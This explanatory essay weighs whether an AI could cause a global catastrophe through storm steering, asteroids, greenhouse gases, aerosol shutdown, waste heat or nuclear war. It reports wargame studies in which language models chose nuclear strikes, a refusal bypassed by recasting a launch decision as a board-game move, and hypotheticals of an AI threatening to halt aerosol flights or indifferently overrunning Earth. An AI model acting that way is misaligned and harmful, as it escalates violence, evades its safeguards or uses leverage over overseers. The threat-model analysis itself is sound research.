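Recent AI weather models help mainly by reducing the computing needed to search for a good push. Conventional models need so much computing that researchers can't test many interventions before a storm arrives, so *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses an AI model to search for them instead. But AI models can give misleading answers. When the Japanese researchers used an existing method to search for a way to weaken heavy rain over Kyushu, the rain almost vanished from the forecast, which was probably unrealistic. A newer method, designed to keep the simulated atmosphere physically consistent, only moved the rain south. These models learn from past weather, which includes few deliberate interventions, so someone would still have to check their answers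 against physics and eventually in the real atmosphere.

Even an AI that could steer storms would be far from able to cause a global catastrophe. The deadliest tropical cyclone on record, which struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970, killed at most about half a million people, less than a thousandth of the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Weather could kill that many people only through hunger, and an AI would have to ruin harvests on several continents at once, probably for more than one season. It would need to run equipment across whole oceans for months while meteorologists watched.

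### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson wrote their essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do, however much computing power it has. Instruments have limited precision, and quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know the exact state of every atom, so some uncertainty will always remain, and chaos amplifies it.

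Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks, however intelligent the player is.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to a story about a confined AI. The AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous because something in the chain would be impossible to predict, but admits that few people's worries about AI depend on the story.

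Critics reply that an AI wouldn't need to predict so much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't plan. Its example is a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stays upright if someone vibrates it fast enough. In the comments on the forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader calls chaotic systems "steerable systems", because a weak influence can move them a long way. Another points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it.

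The critics are right about steering. AI Impacts itself accepts that people can partly control the weather if they adjust their inputs every day, and says elsewhere that, in general, corrections must come faster than the errors grow. For example, one-hour forecasts were enough to weaken the simulated cyclone over three days.

But steering requires continual access, because the controller has to keep measuring the system and pushing it. If the controller loses contact, the system soon drifts off course. Another commenter adds that anyone else who can influence the system can cancel a push, and may need much less intelligence to do so. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to any plan that relies on one tiny act and a long chain of consequences, including plans a superintelligence might devise that nobody could foresee. The objection is weak against an AI that already runs the equipment, since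 that AI has the access it needs to keep correcting the system.

### Pushing an asteroid

A single push is far more useful against an asteroid, because astronomers can usually predict an asteroid's path for decades. Chaos affects orbits too, but much more slowly than it affects the weather. What makes a small push effective is time. A slight change in speed alters how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, so it drifts further from its old schedule with every orbit:

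shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before it reaches Earth shifts it by about 9,500 kilometres, or one and a half times the Earth's radius, which is enough to turn a hit into a miss.

It could also turn a miss into a hit, an idea that people sometimes called "Ivan's Hammer" during the Cold War. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, made the best-known case against developing deflection technology too early. They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, mostly by ending agriculture, and that the natural chance of such an impact was one in a few thousand per century. They thought that misuse, whether by a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician, was probably a greater danger. Since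 a survey would give decades of warning, the world could wait until it found a threatening object. (Comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those was beyond anyone's means.)

Their argument depends on how often a suitable asteroid can be found. From the 100 or so large asteroids then known, they expected only about one a century to pass close enough for someone to redirect it at the Earth. They thought a full survey would find about 2,000, which would mean one suitable asteroid every five years. Astronomers have since found most of the large ones, and the total is closer to 1,000, so by the same reasoning an attacker might wait about a decade.

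Even then, changing the asteroid's timing helps only if its orbit almost crosses the Earth's. If the asteroid was going to pass at the distance of the Moon, the attacker would need to change its velocity by about 40 centimetres per second ten years ahead. Sagan and Ostro warned that a single push that changed its velocity by much more than a metre per second would break it apart.

NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The crash shortened the moonlet's orbit by about 33 minutes and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. So deflection works, but an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across has more than 800 times the volume of Dimorphos. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second would take about 3,000 DART-sized impacts or the use of nuclear explosives, and Sagan and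 Ostro expected that a series of nuclear explosions would be needed. A few spacecraft could redirect an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, but its impact would devastate a region rather than the world.

Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one. Debris from the crash made the push on Dimorphos about 3.6 times larger than the spacecraft alone would have given, and that factor depends on what the asteroid is made of. Pushing too hard does little harm when defending but would make an attacker miss, so the attacker would have to measure the result and correct it, probably several times over the years.

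Other countries would also have those years to notice the change and respond. Sagan and Ostro doubted that countries would share all their tracking data, but observatories around the world now pool measurements of near-Earth asteroids in a public database. A push of one centimetre per second would put an asteroid roughly 950 kilometres off course after a year, which is enough for telescopes to notice. Another space power could then try to push it back, though it would need twice as large a push with five years left as with ten. Sagan and Ostro thought it unrealistic to rely on rival countries to cancel out each other's misuse, and a country without suitable spacecraft could not push the asteroid back. Still, the long delay makes this a poor weapon. In *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also argues against treating it as a serious risk.

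Astronomers can already do the calculations, so an AI would add little to them. It would still have to obtain the rockets and either thousands of impactors or nuclear explosives, then keep control of the mission for years.

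## Changing the climate with gases, aerosols or waste heat

To change the climate of the whole planet, an AI would only have to alter how much energy the Earth absorbs or gives off, and keep it altered for years. It would not have to aim anything, whereas aiming is most of the difficulty in using a storm or an asteroid.

Climate scientists express such a change as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre averaged over the Earth's surface. The planet warms until it radiates the extra energy back to space. On mainstream estimates:

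eventual warming in °C ≈ 0.8 × radiative forcing

The factor could plausibly be 0.6 or 1, and it may change in a much hotter climate. Without feedbacks it would be only about 0.3. Feedbacks raise it because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and because melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. The oceans take decades to warm, which delays much of the effect.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects estimates of how much warming life could withstand. Warming of about 6°C might cause ecosystems to collapse around the world. At about 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water.

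A tenth of humanity could die at lower temperatures than that, because people need harvests and working governments as well as air they can survive in. The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp argues in ScienceBlog's *Climate change potential to end humanity dangerously underexplored* that climate change could become catastrophic "even at modest levels of warming", because it could set off financial crises, wars and disease outbreaks.

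### Very potent greenhouse gases

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND looked for ways an AI could use the climate to kill everyone. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that ordinary global warming would not do it, because survivors could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would heat the Earth until there was "no environmental niche left for humanity".

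Making a few hundred million tonnes of synthetic greenhouse gases would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Western, Rigby and colleagues (2025), in *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases*, estimate that emissions of these gases in 2023 had the same warming effect as 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of them warm the climate a few thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so the gas itself probably weighed about a million tonnes. A few hundred million tonnes would therefore equal several centuries of emissions at the present rate. The synthetic greenhouse gases now in the air add about 0.41 watts per square metre.

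RAND's figure also looks low for extinction. *Persistent fluorinated greenhouse gases*, a page from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), puts the warming effect of one such gas over a century at 24,300 times that of carbon dioxide, about the highest of any known gas. By that measure, 300 megatons would equal 7.3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, producing a forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre and eventual warming of about 5°C. That could easily be a global catastrophe, but the polar regions would stay habitable, and by RAND's reasoning about ordinary warming some people would survive there. Three times as much gas would cause about 15°C of warming. So the claim that no niche would remain holds only at the very top of "a few hundred" megatons, or if feedbacks are stronger than usually estimated.

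An effort on this scale would be hard to hide. AGAGE, the monitoring network that Western and colleagues use, has measured trace gases since 1978, and their global estimates rely on seven of its stations between Svalbard and Tasmania. Long-lived gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so a release anywhere would eventually reach these stations, where most measurements are repeatable to within one percent. Releasing 300 megatons over 30 years would take ten megatons a year, about ten times the present emissions of all synthetic greenhouse gases.

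Scientists have detected much smaller releases. Countries had agreed to end production of CFC-11, which damages the ozone layer, by 2010. A few years later its emissions rose by roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, a thousandth of the rate in the example. Researchers reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019, and emissions then fell. Western and colleagues count this among the network's notable results, along with evidence that emissions of another gas had not fallen as far as officially reported.

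The CFC-11 case also shows that detection can be slow, since about five years passed between the first rise and its discovery. Western and colleagues treat their estimates for the latest two years as preliminary, and they cannot use their global model to identify which country a gas came from. Detection also does not guarantee that anyone acts. Umweltbundesamt notes that in 2018 a European research centre reported a growing gap between the declared emissions of one very persistent gas and the amount in the air. The concentration of that gas is still rising.

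An AI might try to avoid detection by the instruments by storing the gas and releasing it all at once, a possibility covered in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). But if a stockpile of 300 megatons leaked one percent a year, it would emit three times as much of it as the world does now. Inspectors could also notice the huge chemical industry needed to make the gas, with its own suppliers, power stations and workers.

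RAND concludes that nobody could cause extinction this way by accident, because the builders would have to hide what they were doing. According to The Sociable, the report also says it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The obstacle is the size of the industry, which an AI would have to build or take over just as a human conspiracy would. A smaller catastrophe might not require that intent, because an AI running ordinary factories could vent these gases to save money. Governments would then probably have years to shut the factories down, but they could not recover the gas already released.

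### Reflective particles in the stratosphere

If such gases did escape, governments might try to offset their warming by reflecting sunlight. The best-known proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray tiny particles, or a gas that forms them, to create a haze like the one that cools the Earth after a large volcanic eruption. Nobody has done this on a scale that would affect the global climate. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that advocates increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy, now that warming has exceeded 1.5°C for months at a time.

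The haze would leave the greenhouse gases where they were, so if the flights stopped, the hidden warming would arrive in a rush. Researchers call this termination shock. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, cite a half-life of about eight months for the particles, which gives:

share of the haze left after *t* months ≈ 0.5^(*t*/8)

If flights stopped, 92 percent of the haze would remain after one month, half after eight months and an eighth after two years. Temperatures would take several years to adjust fully, and operators who resumed flights within the first few months could avoid the shock altogether.

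The danger of suddenly losing the haze depends on how much warming it had been offsetting. Parker and Irvine, whose work Tang and Kemp discuss, define a termination shock as warming of at least 0.3°C per decade, which requires the haze to have offset about 0.6°C. Losing a haze that had offset several degrees would be far more dangerous. Tang and Kemp calculate that even 6°C of warming spread over centuries would be ten times faster than the warming during the Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record.

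Something would have to stop the flights and keep them stopped. In 2013 Baum and two colleagues described a possible "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic causes society to collapse, nobody maintains the haze, and rapid warming then hits people who have already lost their food supplies and governments. They thought the plausible worst cases included human extinction. They concluded that the decision to use aerosols should depend on whether a double catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophe from climate change alone.

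Tang and Kemp reach a similar view after considering the other dangers. They find no known way for the haze itself to cause a global catastrophe by affecting ecosystems. Its effects on farming and disease look modest but uncertain. They worry most about latent risk, meaning danger that stays dormant until some other shock activates it. A severe solar storm could ground aircraft and disable satellites and power grids at the same time. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm range from about 0.5 to 20 percent per decade. After a nuclear war, survivors might face cooling from both smoke and haze, then sudden warming.

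Critics reply that termination shock is easy to prevent because countries would have strong reasons to keep the flights going. Parker and Irvine calculate that the system would still be affordable if the G20 countries lost three quarters of their economic output. Tang and Kemp answer that governments do not reliably buy cheap protection. Three billion more doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought benefits worth about $17 trillion for at most $120 billion, but they were still not supplied.

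The critics are probably right about any disaster that a few capable governments survive, since even one country with suitable aircraft could restart the flights. Their assumption that the haze would mask only a little warming is less convincing, because if governments turn to aerosols as an emergency remedy, the planet will already be very hot. Tang and Kemp limit the danger to the thickest hazes and the greatest shocks, and think that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk.

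Operators would have to adjust the flights constantly, and Tang and Kemp suggest they might hand the job to a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Such a system might extrapolate badly from incomplete data, and its operators might not understand its decisions. An error that cooled the planet too much would be fairly easy to undo, because the haze fades within a couple of years. Dependence seems more dangerous, because after decades of automated control perhaps nobody would know how to run the flights without the AI. It could then threaten to stop them. On the other hand, an automated fleet might keep flying through a pandemic that incapacitated human crews, which would remove one way a double catastrophe could happen.

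An AI could also attack the system from outside. Tang and Kemp compare the risk to the ransomware attack that shut down an American fuel pipeline in May 2021. A pipeline shutdown stops deliveries at once, but a month without flights would thin the haze by only about 8 percent. The AI would have to keep every suitable aircraft grounded for a year or more while governments that knew exactly what was wrong tried to get them flying again. It would be very unlikely to manage that unless something else had already crippled those governments.

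Finally, an AI might thicken the haze enough to cool the planet and ruin harvests. Tang and Kemp agree with earlier writers that states are unlikely to use aerosols as a weapon, because the effects are imprecise and hard to manage. This reasoning applies less to an AI that does not need food and would not mind harming every country. But the AI would have to keep a large fleet flying for several growing seasons, and the people it was starving would be able to see it.

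### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. When the energy comes from fossil fuels or nuclear reactions, that heat adds to what the Sun supplies. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing as fast as it was then, the heat people produce would rival the Sun's within two hundred years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the idea to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would probably want more energy and computing power for almost any goal, and that it could kill people as a side effect of building the industry to supply them, even if it did not hate anyone. Heat from that industry is one way this might happen.

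Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, which is 0.04 watts for each of the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. Balbi and Lingam cite a figure of 2.7 watts per square metre for greenhouse gases. A 300-fold increase in power use would raise the heat it releases to about 12 watts per square metre.

| Power use | Heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming without feedbacks | Eventual warming with feedbacks | Years to reach it at 2.3% growth | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
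|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C | – | – |
| 30 times today | 1.2 | 0.4°C | 1°C | 150 | 13 |
| 300 times today | 12 | 3.6°C | 10°C | 250 | 22 |
| 3,000 times today | 120 | 31°C | beyond the rule's range | 350 | 31 |

The estimate of warming without feedbacks comes from Balbi and Lingam's formula, which balances incoming and outgoing energy and leaves out changes in the atmosphere. They call its results underestimates. In their check for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The figure of 10°C is therefore very rough, and the oceans would delay much of the warming until after the 22 years.

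The exact amount of heat people can survive hardly matters if industry grows steadily. At 30 percent annual growth, an industry releasing 12 watts of heat per square metre would release 120 less than nine years later. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1 percent annual growth would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a model of when the surface would reach 100°C, called the "Kelvin Limit", though people would die long before then.

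One objection is that growth in energy use will not continue. It has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1800, and Balbi and Lingam warn that assuming any constant rate is questionable. Growth of 30 percent a year is physically possible, but it would mean doubling the world's power supply every 2.6 years and building the mines and factories needed to do so. Solar capacity grew several hundredfold between 2004 and 2024, but it started from almost nothing and relied on an existing economy thousands of times larger. To grow this fast, an AI would need machines that could build more machines with very little human labour, and nobody knows how fast they could multiply.

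The amount of heat added also depends on the power source. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so on Balbi and Lingam's figures, ideal panels would add at most about 30 percent as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil power. But supplying 300 times today's power use, or 6,000 terawatts, would require about 160 million square kilometres of panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, which is more than all the land on Earth. A growing solar-powered industry would therefore take over farmland long before it produced enough heat to endanger people.

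Another objection is that the AI could get rid of the heat. It could move its industry into space, which Balbi and Lingam list as one possible future for a growing civilisation. It could also cancel 12 watts per square metre by reflecting about 5 percent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. So a superintelligence that wanted people to live could probably keep the planet cool, but the argument is about one that doesn't care whether they live, which would have little reason of its own to do this. Warming from 15°C to 25°C would be disastrous for farmers but would have little effect on the AI's power stations. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine running at 800 kelvin would fall from 64 percent to nearly 63 percent.

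The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a late stage of the problem. After ten years of growth at 30 percent, waste heat would be only a fifth of today's greenhouse forcing, while the AI's industry would use more than ten times as much power as the human economy does now. If people could not stop it by then, they would already have lost control, and they might well die from lack of land or water before the heat harmed them.

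### Speed, visibility and intent

| | Potent gases | Stopping an aerosol programme | Waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades to make and release, then decades of warming that lasts for centuries | Half the haze gone in eight months, most of the warming within years | About 22 years at 30% growth, with nearly three quarters of the heat added in the last five |
| Visibility | Factories visible beforehand; gas measurable in the air after release | Obvious almost at once | Industry obvious many years before the heat matters |
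| Need for intent | Needed for extinction, according to RAND | None; a war or breakdown is enough | None; indifference is enough |

People would probably see any of these coming, so secrecy would help an AI much less here than in a false warning of attack. The two routes that need no malice, waste heat and termination shock, also depend on conditions that do not exist today. Waste heat would be a danger only if an AI already ran most of the world's industry. An ordinary software failure could lead to termination shock, but only if governments had spent years using aerosols to mask several degrees of warming and some other disaster had stopped them from restarting the aerosol flights.

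## Starting a nuclear war through false warnings, bad advice or misled leaders

A nuclear war could start within an hour of a false alarm, whereas warming would take decades to kill a tenth of humanity. Nuclear arsenals are also the clearest example of a system that needs only a trigger to cause a catastrophe. Nine states own about 12,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia keep roughly 2,000 of them on missiles that can launch within minutes. An AI could start a nuclear war without building or seizing any of these weapons. It would only have to convince one of the nine states to use them, and it could do that by mistake.

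### From sensor to launch order

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. A state that wants to fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive has to complete four steps in that time.

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, usually within a minute or so.
2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signal is real. Ground radars can confirm it only once the missiles have climbed above the horizon, perhaps 10 to 15 minutes after launch.
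3. Senior commanders brief the head of state, who may have less than ten minutes to decide.
4. Crews check that the order is authentic and fire, which takes a few more minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a false alarm reached the second step. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he had little faith in the new system. The radars never detected any missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

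Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had called the warning real. But he called it false because he doubted that such an attack made sense, a judgment the computer could not make.

Britain and France don't work under this time limit, because they keep submarines hidden at sea from which they could retaliate days later. Their leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes. The United States and Russia could wait too, but they keep the option of launching on warning.

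### False or corrupted warnings

An AI could misread sensor data, or an attacker (human or AI) could put false data into the computers that officers rely on. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. As the United States modernises these systems, AI could change how they process, check and present information.

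Bad data has caused alarms before. In November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

The main barrier to starting a war through a false warning is the US military's practice of seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor. The two work on different physical principles, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. An attacker would have to deceive both, on networks that are mostly closed to the outside. The barrier would be much weaker if a single AI system combined both feeds and gave officers only its conclusion, because one error in that system could defeat both checks.

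Fewer false alarms would not automatically make war less likely. Suppose that a real surprise attack comes once a century and that the system gives one false alarm a year. Only one alarm in 101 is real, so officers have good reason to doubt each one. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, half of all alarms would be real, and officers would be readier to believe the next. The danger depends on both numbers:

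false alarms acted on per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

If leaders went from acting on one false alarm in 1,000 to one in ten, they would cancel out the hundredfold improvement.

### Forged evidence in a crisis

In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, saw a fake news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there. Writing that story didn't require AI, but an AI could produce something far more convincing, such as a fake recording of a general giving orders, with matching documents and witnesses.

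Even a very persuasive AI would find it hard to start a nuclear war this way if there were no crisis already. Intelligence agencies would compare the forgery with their own sources, leaders could telephone each other, and a fake video would not make missiles appear on radar. Forgery would be more dangerous during a war or a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst and may have stopped talking. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A forgery that made an ordinary war more likely, or convinced a government that its enemy was preparing to strike, could make a later false alarm much easier to believe.

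### Sensors that make a state fear for its weapons

AI could also raise the risk of war by working well. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon. Deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to punish the attacker. Some of those weapons would survive because they are hidden, and AI could help an attacker find them because it is good at searching through images and signals.

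Suppose a country hides 50 missile launchers. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 50 is 0.5 percent, and about five would survive. At 99 percent, the chance of destroying them all is about 60 percent. A seemingly modest improvement in sensing could therefore make an attack tempting.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. It argues that AI is becoming part of the systems that predict a launch and identify what to disable. A prediction is a much weaker basis for war than a missile in flight, because the predicted attack might never have happened.

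Countries can counter better sensors by getting better at hiding their weapons. They can move launchers or use decoys, and seawater blocks most of the signals that might reveal a submarine. An attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But the country under threat does not know how good the other side's sensors are. If it fears the worst, it may keep more missiles ready to fire or let local commanders launch them, and either would make the next false alarm more dangerous.

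### Advice, and experiments with simulated crises

In the remaining route, an AI adviser recommends escalation and a leader agrees. The leader's ability to refuse or consult human advisers is a real barrier, but it weakens as the time for a decision shrinks. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people may come to rely on such advice so heavily that the AI effectively makes the decisions.

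Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave in such crises. Eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary nation for 14 simulated days. Every day they could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games. The team told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

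GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the games. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.13 and 0.21 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Because the models took hundreds of actions per game, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear actions in each neutral game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attacks about 7 percent of the time.

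Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

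At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the crisis reached threats of strategic attack, which would destroy an enemy's homeland. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some moves more extreme to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

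The rules of Payne's game partly explain these results. The side that escalates further gains territory, and enough territory wins. The game treats all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn, so a player had much less to lose from nuclear weapons than a real leader would. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on everything he measured, and that he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of a scenario's other details.

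Two studies from August 2026 instead asked models for single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

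The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

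Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision at the end of an imaginary conflict. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Four of the models launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every version of the test. Others were more hesitant, and some of their launch rates varied with the language used. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a further test with English prompts, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

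Touchent also describes a technical barrier that is easy to get around. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they all answered when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
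|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a long crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Win a crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Decide whether to strike a defenceless enemy | 93 to 100% of runs |

No single figure from these experiments can therefore be used as the probability that a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. A real adviser would have different instructions and documents, and a human user who could argue with it. None of these studies measured whether an AI's advice changes what a human leader decides. Jensen and colleagues also did not ask human experts the same questions, so we don't know whether experts would have threatened nuclear use less often than the AI models did.

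The experiments are better evidence about reliability. A deadline, a change of language or asking again can change the advice completely, and a leader who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the answer could have been different. Crises usually come with deadlines, so a government could not assume that a model that was cautious in peacetime tests would stay cautious in a crisis.

### Pledges and practice in late 2026

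Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, they are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. China and the United States publicly agreed on this in November 2024. India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, where a 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

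In 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded that humans keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although each has made the narrower pledge about decisions to use the weapons. Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind states.

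Diplomacy since then has produced little. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In October the UN announced a new initiative on military AI, but according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* ("Digital warfare and military AI"), the United States thinks the UN is the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence.

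The US military appears to be using AI in nuclear command only cautiously so far. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area of progress. But according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, in August 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, listed integrating AI among the command's modernisation efforts. Much less is public about Russia and China.

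The pledges of human control address the least likely danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. A president can comply with them and still order a strike because of a false warning, a forged message or bad advice. To cover those cases, governments would have to agree on rules for the information that reaches the president, such as a ban on launching unless two sensors, with their data processed separately, both detect an attack. Such rules would be hard to verify because no state wants to show others how its warning system works.

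### From war to famine

The larger danger from nuclear war is nuclear winter, global cooling caused by soot from burning cities, since the explosions themselves might not kill a tenth of humanity. Carl Sagan helped to develop the theory in 1983. A very intense fire lifts its own smoke, and sunlight heats the black soot so that it rises further. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within a week or two, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can block sunlight for years.

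In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. They assumed that international food trade would stop.

| Imagined war | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
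| India and Pakistan, 250 small warheads | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia with allies, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

On these estimates even a regional war could pass the threshold for a global catastrophe, but only because of the famine. Most of the argument is therefore about the soot:

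soot in the stratosphere = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

If each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27.

In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated in more detail the fires from a war with 100 small warheads. They found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, not 5 million, and that the climate would barely change. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn and had ended the simulated fire too soon. The Los Alamos researchers ran further simulations in response and kept their conclusion. In 2022 two other scientists found that smoke plumes reach the stratosphere only with the help of heat released by condensing water vapour.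 The original Los Alamos fire simulation left out that heat, so it probably underestimated how high the smoke would go.

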